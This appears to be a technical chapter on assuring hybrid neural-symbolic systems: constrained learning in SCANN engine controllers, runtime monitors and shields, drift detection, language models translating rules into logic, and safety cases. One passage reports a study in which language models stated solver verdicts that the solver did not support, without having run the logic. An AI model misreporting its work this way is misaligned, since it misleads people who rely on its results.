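
The checks fit into the W-shaped lifecycles at different stages:

| Stage | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and first hazard analysis | Contradictions, gaps and disagreements between experts | Situations for which nobody thought of a symbol |
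| Data and knowledge management | Number of mappings that fit the rules and the planned data | Errors caused by poor images or wrong labels |
| Training | Disagreement between several trained networks | Shortcuts that all the networks share |
| Learning verification | Concept accuracy on labelled images, and tests generated from the rules | Conditions absent from the test images |
| Implementation | The same image tests on the converted model | The same conditions |

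The early checks take little effort because they don't need a trained network. If the count shows that two symbols are interchangeable, developers can still add a task or decide to label those two concepts. If they discover this after training, they might have to collect new data and repeat the first V.

Developers should return to the first row whenever a rule changes, even if the network stays the same. SLANN's second hazard analysis covers rule changes that result from further learning. If the network feeds a separate program, analysts also need to ask whether the edited rule depends on a distinction that the network never had to learn under the old rules. In the ambulance example, a few hundred labelled images showing pedestrians but no red lights would have been enough to expose the swap.

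## Learning and monitoring after deployment

A system that passes every check before delivery can still become unsafe in service, because the network may continue to learn and the machine and its surroundings change. SLANN allows static learning in service, in which training adjusts the network's parameters within set limits. Kurd and Kelly designed SCANN, their fuzzy-rule network, to stay within those limits after every adjustment. Developers can also add a separate component that checks a network's outputs and replaces unsafe ones.

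### How SCANN blends its rules

In SCANN's fuzzy rules, a speed can be high to any degree between 0 and 1, and a rule about high speeds applies to the same degree. Several rules can therefore apply at once, and the network blends their outputs.

The main example is a controller for the inlet guide vanes of a jet engine. The vanes turn the incoming air so that it meets the compressor blades at a suitable angle. If the angle is wrong, the engine can surge, meaning violent pulsations in the airflow reduce thrust or destroy the engine. The controller takes the speed of the engine's high-pressure shaft as a percentage and outputs a vane angle. One of its rules is "if the speed is low, set the vanes to 32°".

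Kurd and Kelly, in *Using SCANNs in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, describe six layers:

1. The input layer receives the speed.
2. The second layer calculates how far the speed belongs to each fuzzy set, such as "low" or "high". The degree rises in a straight line from 0 at one edge of the set to a peak and falls back to 0 at the other edge.
3. If there are several inputs, the third layer combines their degrees for each rule.
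4. The fourth layer scales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. The fifth layer calculates the output of each rule.
6. The last layer adds up these outputs, weighted by the scaled degrees.

Suppose one set covers speeds from 70% to 83%, the next covers 80% to 91%, and membership in each peaks at the middle of its range. A speed of 82% belongs to the first set to degree 0.15 and to the second to degree 0.36. Dividing each degree by their sum gives weights of 0.30 and 0.70. If the first set's rule gives a vane angle of 20° and the second's gives 16°, the vanes move to 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 16 = 17.2°.

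A weighted average of this kind cannot leave the range of the values that go into it. If *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i*, and its output *yᵢ* lies between the limits *lᵢ* and *uᵢ*, then

min *lᵢ* ≤ ∑ *wᵢyᵢ* ≤ max *uᵢ*

where the minimum and maximum cover the rules that apply. Learning can move every output within its limits and shift the edges of the sets, and the inequality still holds. It only requires that at least one rule applies, since otherwise the fourth layer would have to divide by zero. SCANN's fuzzy sets must therefore cover every valid speed.

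The guarantee can be weak where rules overlap. In the gas turbine study, the limits for the two rules above are 17° to 30° and 9.87° to 20°. At 82%, where both rules apply, the inequality permits any angle from 9.87° to 30°.

The inequality also describes a simplified SCANN. In the full version, each rule's output can be a linear function of the inputs, such as an angle that falls by 1.5° for each percentage point of speed. SCANN cuts this output off at the rule's limits, so the inequality still holds. However, the blend can exceed a limit on how fast the angle changes even when each rule stays within it. Suppose the first rule gives 24° at 80%, where the second begins to apply, and the second gives 15° at 83%, where the first stops. The blend then falls by 9° over three percentage points, or 3° per point, although the limit for each rule is 2°. Where such limits matter, Kurd and Kelly replace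 the weighted average with a different function, *y*\*, which has to connect the two rules without exceeding the limits. No function could do so in this case, because the angle may fall by only 6° over those three points, so learning must never reach these values.

### Setting the limits and learning within them

The limits come from hazard analysis. Analysts apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to the vane angle and its rate of change, first for the whole controller and then for each rule.

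| Possible failure | Constraint on SCANN |
|---|---|
| The angle is too large or too small | Each rule's output has a lower and an upper limit |
| A valid speed produces no output, or an invalid speed produces one | The fuzzy sets cover all valid speeds and no others |
| The angle changes too fast, too slowly or in the wrong direction | Each rule's slope has limits, which also apply where rules overlap |

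At low speeds, for example, the angle must be constant and between 25.3° and 32°. Kurd and Kelly think such limits can realistically be obtained, because engine manufacturers already use similar ones to validate conventional controllers. Their own figures are only examples, since their engine model is deliberately inaccurate.

In service, SCANN tests each adjustment on a copy of its parameters. The learning algorithm changes the copy to fit a new training example, and a program checks the copy against all the constraints. If the copy passes, it replaces the current parameters. If it fails, the engine keeps using the current ones, and the algorithm saves the example to try again later with smaller adjustments.

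None of this protects the engine from a faulty speed sensor. Suppose the shaft turns at 95% of full speed but the sensor reports 60%. SCANN then sets the vanes to at least 25.3°, which satisfies every constraint for the reported speed, but the limit for the true speed is 15°. Kurd and Kelly accept this restriction and treat the inputs as outside SCANN's scope.

### The gas turbine study

The 2005 walkthrough of SLANN used a computer model of the Rolls-Royce Spey engine. The conventional controller sets the vanes to 32° below 78% speed and 10° above 91%, with a straight line in between. Kurd and Kelly started with only two rules, for low and very high speeds, and trained the network on 91 examples of the conventional schedule. Dynamic learning added two rules for the speeds in between, with angles of 31° and 29°. The second hazard analysis set upper limits of 30° and 20° for these rules. A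 check found violations, so training resumed until none remained.

The researchers then trained the finished network on four sets of data and ran the engine model through a hard acceleration and deceleration.

| Measurement | Requirement | Conventional schedule | Improved schedule | Hazardous data | Hazardous data, unstable learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 6.96% | 5.19% | 7.39% | 5.17% |
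| Low-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.51% | 9.48% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 1,713 °C | 1,558 °C | 1,559 °C | 1,544 °C | 1,559 °C |
| High-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 100.5% | 100.5% | 100.6% | 100.5% |

The surge margin measures how far the engine is from surging. The results for hazardous data matter most for safety. The hazardous examples broke every safety requirement, and in the last column the researchers also made the learning steps so large that training did not settle. The engine still met the criteria. The study did not compare these results with those of an unconstrained network, so it is unclear how much danger the constraints averted.

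The improved schedule raised average thrust from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons, or about 6%, but used nearly all the spare surge margin, which fell from 1.96 to 0.19 percentage points above the requirement. The researchers found this schedule by tuning it by hand, and the network then learned it safely. Engineers could have given the same schedule to a controller that never learns.

The study supports the claim that SCANN can learn without breaking its limits. Adapting to wear is a main reason for learning in service, but all four runs in the table used an engine without wear, so the study doesn't show whether SCANN would adapt usefully to a worn one.

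Rejected adjustments can help reveal faults. Kurd and Kelly suggest training a SCANN on the vanes' actual positions, purely to monitor them. If the vanes begin to stick, more and more training examples will require outputs outside the limits, and a log of the rejections can alert maintenance staff. Poor data can produce the same pattern, so someone still has to find the cause.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

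Four years later, Kurd and colleagues used example figures to illustrate their objection to fixed limits. In normal running, the required surge margin is 6.6%. If the aircraft has to avoid a collision, the required margin falls to 1% and the limit on turbine blade temperature rises from 813 to 1,730 °C, because a damaged engine is then a smaller risk than a collision.

The improved schedule from 2005 had a margin of 5.19%, so it would have failed the 6.6% requirement. Both papers use example figures, so this does not mean the schedule was dangerous. But the choice between two plausible limits would have decided whether the engine could have the extra thrust.

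Limits for controllers with several inputs are also hard to work out by hand, because SCANN needs a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets. With four sets per input, one input needs four rules, three inputs need 64 and five need 1,024. The 2005 study lists eight failure modes for each rule, so five inputs would give analysts 8,192 cases to consider. They can't analyse each controller separately, because the vanes, fuel flow and exhaust nozzle all affect the same engine.

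Kurd and colleagues propose managing the risk while the engine runs:

1. Sensors report the state of the engine and the aircraft, and a model predicts how the risks will develop.
2. Software ranks the current safety objectives, for example by putting thrust above blade life during an evasive manoeuvre.
3. A search algorithm looks for suitable controller settings, starting from a catalogue of solutions that engineers prepared in advance.
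4. A detailed engine model predicts the effects of each candidate, and the software discards those that don't reduce the risk enough.
5. The system changes over to the new settings gradually and plans again when its assumptions no longer hold.

Each step can introduce a new hazard. A faulty sensor could make the software respond to an emergency that does not exist, and an inaccurate model could let through settings that cause a surge. If the search takes too long, a plan to slow an overspeeding shaft may arrive after the turbine has overheated. A sudden change of settings could make the output jump. Kurd and colleagues discuss all of these hazards and describe their proposal as a framework that still needs much work.

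The proposal is also meant for "unexpected" conditions, but it covers only those that analysts have thought of in advance, such as extreme blade temperatures. For those conditions, developers could instead prepare a few complete sets of limits and analyse each set, and every switch between them, before the engine flies. Kurd and colleagues reasonably object that a similar method, which chooses among predefined controllers, is too rigid because the real situation may match none of them. Still, for a system that needs certification, a few tested modes seem preferable to settings that nobody has seen before the emergency.

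### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks behaviour in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. Kurd and Kelly consider SCANN's built-in constraints more powerful, because conventional monitors make little provision for functions that change. But a monitor that uses different information from SCANN can catch faults that SCANN cannot. A monitor that only checks the vane angle against SCANN's own limits can detect only software or hardware failures. One that estimates the surge margin from pressure sensors could also detect a wrong speed reading.

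Evidence from ordinary software suggests that simple checks help less than developers may expect. *On the Effectiveness of Run-Time Checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005) tested run-time checks on thousands of programs submitted to a programming website for three mathematical tasks. In one task, the answer was a percentage. Checking that it was not negative had almost no effect, and checking that it did not exceed 100 helped a little. A better check split the task into two halves and tested whether their results were consistent with the answer for the whole.

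The checks worked best on very unreliable programs. On average, they reduced undetected failures by less than a factor of two for groups of programs that failed undetected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 runs. For one of the tasks, comparing the outputs of two independently written programs reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 over much of the range. Most of the programmers were probably students and the programs were small, so these factors do not carry over to neural networks. The reason for the difference probably does carry over, because a wrong answer can easily be a plausible percentage, but two different programs are less likely to produce the same wrong answer.

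When a monitor finds a problem, a fallback controller can take over. It should be simple enough for conventional verification, even if it performs worse. The conventional vane schedule is the obvious fallback for the engine, but it would break the limits that the monitor enforces. At 84% speed it gives about 22°, while the 2005 study's limits for SCANN allow at most 20°. With limits for a real engine, a team would have to resolve such a conflict before delivery.

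The team also has to plan how control passes from the network to the fallback. If SCANN has set the vanes to 14° and the fallback would set them to 22°, an immediate switch could disturb the airflow, while a gradual one passes through angles that neither controller would have set. The monitor should wait until conditions have been normal for some time before it returns control to the network, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

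### A shield as a table

A temporal-logic shield differs from a simple output check because it also blocks actions that are harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable.

Suppose a car approaches a red light. The specification is "always: if the light is red, the car is not past the stop line". We divide the road into cells and time into steps. The car can travel at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step the network makes the car brake, hold its speed or go faster, which changes the speed by at most 1. The car then moves at the new speed.

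To build the shield, a program first marks every state in which the car is past the line. It then marks any state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that lead to unmarked states:

| Cells before the line | Stationary | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Hold, faster | Brake, hold, faster | Brake, hold |
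| 1 or 2 | Hold, faster | Brake, hold | Brake |
| 0 | Hold | Brake | None |

If a car is two cells before the line at speed 2 and the network chooses to hold, the car ends the step exactly at the line, which does not break the rule. But it is still moving at speed 2, and braking in the next step would only reduce that to 1, so it would cross the line. The shield therefore replaces "hold" with "brake". The car then moves one cell at speed 1 and can stop in time.

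The table covers every state, so it is a proof for this small model. It does not help a car that is already at the line at speed 2 when the light turns red. Real traffic lights have an amber phase for this reason, and a complete specification would include it. The table also assumes that braking always works. On ice, braking might reduce the speed only every second step. A car three cells before the line at speed 2 would then travel 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 cells before stopping, so it would cross the line even if it braked immediately. Engineers could build a second table for icy roads, but the car would need a reliable way to detect ice.

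Shields raise a further problem if the network learns in service. Renkhoff and colleagues treat notifying the network that the shield has replaced its action as optional, but this information is important for a network that learns from the results of its actions. Without it, the network could choose "hold" two cells before the line and learn from the car's safe stop that holding was a good choice. It would then depend on the shield more and more, and a fault in the shield would leave the car unprotected from everything the network had learned wrongly.

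### Freezing the network or approving updates

If developers freeze the network at delivery, the evidence about it stays valid, but its behaviour may later become wrong. For example, a pump that was safe at 90 °C when new may be unsafe at 86 °C after years of use.

Developers can instead collect data during operation, train a new version separately and approve it before installation. This is slower than SCANN's automatic updates, but people can examine each change. Engine wear usually develops over many flights, so an update at each scheduled service would often be fast enough. All engines of one type could also run the same version. If the networks on 500 engines learned independently, they would all become different, and developers could learn less about the others from experience with one.

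To review an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and compare their outputs. If the two versions of the pump network disagree on 400 of a million readings, engineers can examine all 400, starting with those where only the old version would have stopped the pump. But if the new version runs the pump faster, the pump will soon reach temperatures missing from the recordings, so the team also needs a simulation or a supervised trial.

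Many small updates can add up to a large change. If ten updates each raise the shutdown temperature by 0.5 °C, every reviewer sees a minor adjustment, but the threshold rises by 5 °C in total. Engineers should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version from the last full hazard analysis. SCANN's fixed limits also limit this drift, which is a good reason to keep such limits even when people approve every update.

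### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in the conditions that a network was trained for. One standard way to detect it is a cumulative sum. Suppose the pump's temperature normally averages 70 °C. Each day, software adds the day's average minus 71 to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 10. In normal conditions the total stays near zero. If the average rises to 73 °C, the total grows by 2 each day and triggers the alarm on the sixth day. A lasting rise to 70.5 °C would probably go unnoticed. Engineers can make the test more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms.

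This test detects changes in the inputs, but not changes in the right response to the same inputs, such as when a worn bearing starts to fail at a lower temperature. To detect those, engineers need outcome data, such as inspections and breakdown records. They can also watch how often the shield or monitor intervenes. If a shield used to replace one action in 10,000 and now replaces one in 500, the network, the sensors or the surroundings have probably changed, even if no accident has occurred.

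Engineers can also look for signs of drift in newly extracted rules. In SCANN, the rules are the network's parameters, so engineers can read them directly. With most other networks, they have to repeat the fidelity tests on recent data. Extracting the rules again cannot reveal drift in a frozen network, because its rules stay the same even when the world changes.

### Returning to an earlier stage

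Some changes don't require repeating the whole development process. The following table lists a reasonable stage to restart from for each kind of change. The team redoes that stage, then repeats the later stages that depend on it.

| Change | Where to start again |
|---|---|
| Parameters move within approved limits | No earlier stage, but record the change and review the rules |
| Learning repeatedly runs into a limit | Sensor and data checks, then the hazard analysis behind that limit |
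| The network needs a new rule or unit | Dynamic learning, followed by the second hazard analysis |
| Someone edits a symbolic rule | First hazard analysis, including the meaning of the symbols |
| The network moves to a different processor | Conversion and tests of the converted model |
| A new sensor has a larger error | Data requirements, and any proof that assumes the old error |
| The system will operate in a new climate or for a new purpose | Operational design domain and preliminary hazard identification |
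| An accident reveals a hazard that nobody listed | Preliminary hazard identification |

Engineers may not know at first which row applies. If the pump's learned shutdown temperature falls from 90 to 86 °C, the pump may be wearing out, the thermometer may be reading too low, or some of the training data may be wrong. Comparing the thermometer with a second one is quick and should come before any retraining.

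Until the team knows the cause, using the lower threshold is safer than restoring the last approved version, which would let the pump reach 90 °C even if it is worn. The lower threshold may cause some unnecessary shutdowns. If the pump cools a reactor, operators need a backup pump before they can risk those shutdowns.

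## Language models that write or translate the rules

In the systems described so far, experts wrote the symbolic rules. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can do part of this work by translating ordinary sentences into logic. The symbolic part is then usually a solver, which checks whether a set of formal statements can all be true at once. It can also be a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, or a proof checker such as Lean. All three work only with the formal translation.

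Developers use language models in two ways. During development, a model can draft rules from regulations, manuals and requirements. People can review each rule before it goes into the product, and the product does not need the model. During operation, a model can translate each incoming request, such as a technician's instruction to a robot, into a formula. Usually nobody has time to review these translations, and most users could not read the formulas.

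### A correct answer to the wrong rule

Suppose the pump's manual says: "An overheated pump must shut down unless it is in test mode." A technician asks whether an overheated pump that is not in test mode must shut down. The system answers in four steps:

1. **Text.** The language model receives the sentence and the question.
2. **Formal statement.** It writes the rule as "IF overheated AND NOT test mode THEN shutdown", and the facts as "overheated" and "NOT test mode".
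3. **Solver.** The solver adds "NOT shutdown" and looks for a way to make all the statements true. There is none, so the rule requires a shutdown.
4. **Answer.** The system replies that the pump must shut down.

Now suppose the model mistranslates "unless" as "and", producing "IF overheated AND test mode THEN shutdown". This rule doesn't apply, because the pump is not in test mode. The solver finds that the pump can keep running without breaking any rule, so the system replies that no shutdown is necessary. The solver's reasoning is valid, and a proof checker would confirm it.

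Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, argue that hybrids in which a language model writes or translates the rules move the problem of incorrect reasoning to the translation stage. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the results of badly formalised rules as "incorrect but deterministic". If the system stores the wrong rule, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and users could mistake that consistency for reliability.

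Language models can also fail at the last step, reporting the solver's result. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) had language models translate contract clauses into logic and report what a solver would conclude. All five models sometimes reported a verdict that the solver did not support, without having run the logic. An ordinary program should therefore call the solver and pass on its result.

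### How often translations are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the text and the model. Clark and Katz had three small models translate four collections of sentences. On the three collections of simple sentences, 66% to 74% of the translations matched the reference. On the fourth, whose sentences each combined 7 to 10 properties or relations, 23% matched.

A formula can be syntactically valid and still be wrong. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar checks and retrieved examples to small models that translate into temporal logic. With one model, the share of syntactically valid formulas rose from 10% to 93%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 7% to 38.5%. With a larger model, the share of correct formulas rose from 68.5% to 78.6%.

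Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They judged 450 formulas by hand and concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for engineers. Fifteen requirements are too few to estimate an error rate for a safety case, even if each model translates them many times.

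Legal text was harder. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a solver used the translations to decide whether a contract clause implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 74.5% across the five models, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. Part of the difficulty is that legal text leaves assumptions unstated, and two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the cases. Safety manuals have the same problem. The instruction "Stop the pump if it overheats", for example, depends on a working thermometer but doesn't mention one.

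### Comparing several translations

Developers can look for unclear requirements by translating each one several times and checking whether the translations are equivalent. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times and used a solver to compare the versions. The solver found versions that were not equivalent for 12 requirements. One of these requirements gave air-detection limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and its translations differed for a flow of exactly 200.

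The language model then reworded the unclear requirements until all five translations agreed. This agreement shows that the model translates the new wording consistently, but an engineer still has to decide which limit is safe at 200. Five translations by the same model can also share an error.

The pump's rule is similarly ambiguous. "Unless it is in test mode" could mean that the rule does not apply in test mode, or that the pump must keep running then. A solver can find a situation that only the first reading allows, such as an overheated pump shutting down in test mode. The second reading would also contradict the separate rule that stops the pump at a critical temperature in any mode.

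An expert who cannot read logic can still judge a concrete case. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies this idea to statements about what a program should do. The tool runs the program to test each candidate formula, compares a plain-language description of the formula with the original sentence, and asks the programmer about a case on which the remaining candidates differ. With one model, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. In these experiments, however, software that knew the right answer stood in for the programmer, whereas real programmers will sometimes choose wrongly.

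### Translating back into plain language

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a method that translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver compares the two formulas. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 150 Texas traffic rules, the formulas agreed in 45% of cases at first and 85% after up to three rounds of repair.

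Much of that gain may not reflect better rules. Before each repair, the model identified which step had gone wrong. In about three-quarters of cases it chose the back-translation or the second formula, so the repair left the original formula unchanged.

A small human review suggests that the check is informative but imprecise. One of the researchers examined 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a minor error, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failures were false alarms.

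The method cannot detect an omission that carries through every step. If the first translation drops "unless it is in test mode", the English back-translation will also lack the exception, and the two formulas will agree. Developers should therefore have someone compare the back-translation with the original sentence, especially its exceptions. Amrollahi and colleagues found that exceptions were among the recurring causes of failures that no repair method could fix.

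### Testing and approving drafted rules

Tests can catch an omission if people who have read the source supply the expected results. *Confidently Wrong* proposes that experts write test cases for normal and unusual situations, and that drafted rules must pass these tests before deployment. In the pump example, one test with an overheated pump outside test mode would expose the "unless" error.

Checking the rules for contradictions is a much weaker test. Hall and Eiers introduced a fault into each of their 64 requirements, one at a time. One fault reversed the requirement to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold. None of the 64 faulty sets contained a contradiction. Hall and Eiers detected 63 of the faults by comparing each faulty formula with the original, but a team drafting a rule for the first time has no trusted original.

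Asking another language model to judge the translation is also unreliable. Clark and Katz gave small models 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, and half of the formulas contained a deliberate error. The best judge accepted 99% of the correct formulas but half of the wrong ones. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a manual check found 67% of one system's translations accurate, a very different figure from a language model judge's.

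Experts still need to approve the rules that language models write. At the French company CLEARSY, Claude drafts rules for checking railway signalling data, people review the drafts, and a certified solver applies the rules. Lecomte and Germain (2026) report in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* that 43 of the 147 rules they catalogued from the European specifications can be checked with their track data. The project has formalised 22 of these, along with 60 engineering rules of its own. The review is still under way, so there are no error rates yet.

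One of these rules requires balises, the transponders that send data to passing trains, to be at least 5 metres apart within a group. The solver works in centimetres, so the correct limit is 500. If the model wrote 50 by mistake, the solver would accept balises half a metre apart. Certifying the solver would not prevent this, because the solver would be correctly applying the rule as written.

### Checking translations in operation

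When no expert is available, a program can check each translation. Clark and Katz's tool, FOL-Proof, uses a hand-written grammar of English to derive the possible meanings of a sentence. It accepts the language model's formula only if it can show that the formula is equivalent to one of those meanings.

They tested the tool on ProofWriter, a collection of 20,058 logic questions. A system that used the first translation it could execute answered about 90% of them, and 15% of its answers were wrong. When the system required FOL-Proof to confirm every statement in a problem, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions. On two other collections, it answered 70% and 57% of the questions, again without an error.

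A machine in operation cannot always decline to act, so developers need a safe response to a rejected translation, such as keeping the current settings or asking the operator to choose from a list of approved instructions.

Even an accepted formula can differ from what the speaker meant. FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a reading of "some A is not P", which the grammar permits but people rarely intend. Suppose an operator asks for an alarm "if some sensor is not working". Under that reading, the alarm would not sound until every sensor had failed.

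### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng and colleagues combine many of these ideas in the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a proposal for vehicles, drones and robots. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the stack, a foundation model may propose rules, tests and plans, but an independent tool must check them wherever correctness can be defined formally.

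The stack has three parts and a runtime layer:

- **Symbolic world models and interfaces** are the readable scene descriptions from the first section, together with statements of what each component assumes and promises. For example, a perception component might promise distances accurate to half a metre when visibility exceeds 50 metres.
- **Conformance testing** examines whether the complete system meets its requirements, instead of measuring only the accuracy of its models.
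- **Compositional verification** proves properties of individual components, combines them into claims about the system, and derives runtime monitors from them.
- **The runtime layer** surrounds the learned controller with a monitor, a shield and a verified fallback controller.

Researchers have demonstrated several of the components separately. For example, TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic laws into a small formal language, and conventional software then builds simulated driving tests from the translation. Zheng and colleagues do not report an experiment with the complete stack.

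| Part of the stack | Demonstrated separately | Still a research aim |
|---|---|---|
| World models and interfaces | A drone that reasons about landing sites using symbols derived from its camera images | Showing that the symbols preserve the facts that matter for safety |
| Conformance testing | Simulated driving tests built from traffic laws and accident reports | Measuring whether the tests cover enough situations |
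| Compositional verification | Safety proofs for a learned emergency braking controller combined with a model of the vehicle | Combining proofs, statistics and test results into one claim about a system |
| Runtime layer | Safety calculations during operation for a learned navigation controller | Keeping the evidence valid as models and surroundings change |

The most useful item on the agenda for translation is probably the "living" specification, which links each requirement to its source text, tests, proofs and monitors. If the manufacturer changed the test-mode exception in the pump's manual, the team could use these links to find everything that depends on it. The links would not show whether the original translation was right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a valid formula can omit an important exception and include human review among the checks.

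### Base models from outside suppliers

Most teams will buy access to a language model or download one, and usually will not know what data its developer trained it on. They therefore cannot carry out the data management step of EASA's W-shaped process for the base model. EASA has left generative AI for later rulemaking. The training data may also include public benchmarks and their answers, so acceptance tests should use the team's own unpublished requirements, with formulas that experts have approved.

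Testing a model on sample translations gives only limited assurance. If it translates 300 representative requirements without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a system that translates 10,000 requests a day would get about 100 of them wrong.

Results can also vary between runs with the same model and settings. When Amrollahi and colleagues repeated their procedure, the number of traffic rules that passed ranged from 125 to 132 out of 150. Changing the instructions can have a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 attributed 84% of the failures to the first translation, but only 9% after the researchers reworded the instructions for diagnosing them. Developers should therefore record the model version, instructions and settings behind each translation, and treat a change to any of them as a change to the system.

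The effect of a supplier's update depends on how the team uses the model. If the model only drafted rules during development, an update doesn't change the approved rules in the product, and the team needs to test the new version only before using it for more drafts. If the model translates requests in operation, an update can suddenly change the product's behaviour. The contract should let the team keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one. The team can avoid unannounced updates by running the model on its own computers, although the model's training data may still be unknown.

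The team can compare the old and new versions on recorded requests, as with an update to the pump network, and use a solver to find the formulas that differ in meaning. People also need to check a sample of the formulas that agree, because both versions may make the same mistake.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a team should not have to recertify the whole system if an updated component still meets the guarantees stated in its interface. A translator would have to guarantee that each formula means the same as its sentence, which is hard to check. It is easier to check that the safety rules stay in a fixed set, approved by people, that no translated request can override. A pump, for example, would then stop at its critical temperature even if the model mistranslated an instruction to keep it running.

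## The safety case for a hybrid system

The stages of a lifecycle produce separate records, such as a hazard list, a set of extracted rules, a proof and a monitor's log. A safety case joins these records into one argument that a regulator can examine and dispute. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The top node is the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report, directly supports each one. They also note the assumptions behind each claim so that they can find the affected claims if an assumption proves false.

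### Four criteria for a neural network

Kurd and Kelly drew the top of such a tree for neural networks in 2003, with four criteria:

- The network's mapping from inputs to outputs is safe.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it learns.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

The first criterion originally required the function to be mapped "correctly", meaning that it matched all or part of the desired function. The York researchers later replaced "correctly" with "safely", meaning that developers have controlled the hazards of the mapping. The new wording fits SLANN's "partial-but-safe" basis for certification.

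The later work also lists faults and the failures they can cause:

| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mapping | Wrong weights, an unsuitable structure, units that switch on at the wrong time, misplaced connections | A hazardous output for a valid input, or sudden jumps in the output |
| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | Harmful weight changes, too many added units, slower responses, an unsuitable learning algorithm | Forgetting a safe response, running out of memory, answering too late, or not learning the examples in time |
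| Tolerance of faulty inputs | An input outside the valid range | A hazardous output |
| No hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network | An output that is missing or outside the safe range |

Kurd and Kelly treat the third criterion as optional, because some applications can guarantee valid inputs. SCANN does not cover faulty sensors, so a safety case for the engine controller would need a separate argument about the speed sensor.

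The second criterion is hard to apply when the machine itself changes. A network that still stops a worn pump only at 90 °C is repeatable, but it may no longer be safe. Engineers should therefore judge repeatability against both the current hazard analysis and the network's past outputs.

### Risks that the list lacks

The York researchers meant their list to cover every type of fault, and it covers most places where a fault can appear, but it gives analysts little help with causes outside the network. The training data may be unrepresentative, conditions may change after delivery, the network may misread a symbol, or someone may mistranslate a rule. A network that confuses red lights with pedestrians can have weights that fit its training labels perfectly. Zheng and colleagues point out that the reasoning that follows can then be formally correct but based on a false description of the world.

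The following table combines the York list with these four risks.

| Risk | Stage that should catch it | Evidence | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights or structure | Learning verification | Tests, extracted rules and proofs | Behaviour that all three miss |
| Sudden jumps in output | Second hazard analysis | Limits on the rate of change | Jumps when a fallback takes over |
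| Forgetting | Static learning | A check of each update against the limits | Harmful changes within the limits |
| Too little memory or time | Implementation | Measurements on the final hardware | Rare inputs that take longer |
| Faulty inputs | System design | Tests with simulated sensor faults | Faults that affect all sensors |
| Hazardous outputs | System testing | Tests of the monitor and fallback | Hazards the monitor cannot detect |
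| Unrepresentative data | Data management | Number of examples per condition | Conditions that nobody named |
| Changed conditions | Operation | Drift alarms and inspection records | Changes that neither reveals |
| Misread symbols | Learning verification | Accuracy for each symbol | Rare combinations of symbols |
| Mistranslated rules | Knowledge management | Tests with answers from experts | Exceptions that the experts forgot |

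Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing the proofs, statistics and field records in the third column to a single confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions. Suppose a proof shows that a car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, and tests show that the network sets this symbol correctly for 99% of pedestrians. Together, they support only the claim that the car stops for about 99% of pedestrians, however certain the proof is.

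The safety argument also has to change with the system. Zheng and colleagues propose continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from operation can strengthen or invalidate a claim. For example, a change in typical weather can invalidate the tests that engineers used to set a monitor's alarm threshold, even if the car is still safe. If the symbol "pedestrian" starts to include cyclists, several claims may need new evidence.

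### Process and product arguments

In a process argument, developers argue that they followed the right steps, while in a product argument they argue that the finished system has a particular property. Kurd and Kelly prefer product arguments, so they object to Rodvold's reliance on documentation. For the pump, a proof that the network always orders a shutdown above 90 °C outside test mode addresses the hazard directly, while a complete training log does not.

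Product evidence often depends on the process, though. A test score is meaningful only if the developers kept the test data out of training, and an assessor usually cannot tell this from the model and the score alone. Process evidence is also useful where nobody can state the required property formally, as with recognising pedestrians. Kurd and Kelly accept that the two kinds of argument may be closely linked. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, takes a similar position in *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*. It includes internal audits of whether staff follow its processes as evidence, but also requires a second type of evidence.

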